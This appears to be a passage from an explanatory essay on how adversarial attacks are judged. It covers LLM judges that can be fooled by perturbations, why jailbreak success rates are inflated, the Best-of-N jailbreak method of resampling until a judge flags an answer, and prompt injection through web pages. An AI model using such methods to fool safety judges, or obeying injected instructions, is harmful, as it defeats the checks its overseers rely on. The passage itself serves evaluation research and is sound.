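| Model | Input where its answer changes | Judge's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | mistake | mistake |
| Perfect | 0.5 | mistake | no mistake |
| B | 0.4 | no mistake | no mistake |

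The judge marks correct answers from the perfect model as mistakes, and B is the only model in which it finds none. B is wrong between 0.4 and 0.5, but the judge misses this because it makes the same mistakes.

Choosing a different kind of judge changes the errors but doesn't remove them. Perturbations made for one network often fool others, so an ordinary network may make the same mistake as the tested model, and the mistake then goes undetected. A robust network resists more perturbations, but the MNIST experiments in the previous section suggest that it may also keep the old label after people see a new digit. A judge that is much better than the tested model would be useful, such as a large, slow model that checks a small, fast one, but showing that it is better on these particular images requires human labels. GPT-4 was not accurate enough on the attacked CIFAR-10 images, where it did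 much worse than people.

Attackers can also target a model that acts as the judge. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) tested language models that rate the quality or safety of images. Imperceptible perturbations made these models give inflated scores, and simple adaptations of existing attacks worked on all three types of judge in the study.

### Language models have no usual size limit

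Researchers depend even more on automated judges when they study language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* why limiting the norm of a perturbation doesn't help with jailbreaks. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog changes the correct label, so it isn't an interesting attack, and a norm limit roughly excludes it. But a language model should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the input. An attacker can therefore write any text, and there is no original input from which to measure a distance.

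Without a norm, everything depends on deciding whether an attack succeeded. Early studies searched the answer for certain phrases. Most now ask another language model whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list three problems with this:

- Judges are less accurate than people. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless.
- Attacks can fool the judge as well as the tested model.
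- A defence may use a filter that resembles the judge. It can then get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, and people rated 6,642 of the answers for harmfulness. An automated judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, and disagreed in the other 78%. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) Four other judges then rated 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, and on average did only slightly better than a coin flip.

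The selection makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But only flagged answers count towards an attack's success rate, so errors among them matter most. All four judges were also fairly small or old models by 2026, so a leading model might do better.

The errors affected the attacks unequally. The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to the characters in a prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times, until the judge flags an answer. With so many attempts, it can succeed by finding a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and a quarter of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had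 the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. A minimum-norm search has a similar weakness because it accepts any changed answer.

Using several models as judges didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have found the true class, probably also for image classifiers that share training data.

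Human judgment is an imperfect standard here too. The raters in that study judged whether the model had tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts can't easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

Some attacks on language models can be judged by a known rule. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. If the goal is to make the model send an email, a program can check whether it sent one. Rando and colleagues point to test environments that measure success this way, though adding new tasks to them takes a lot of work. For scientific research, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems, and give perturbations within a norm limit as the example to follow.
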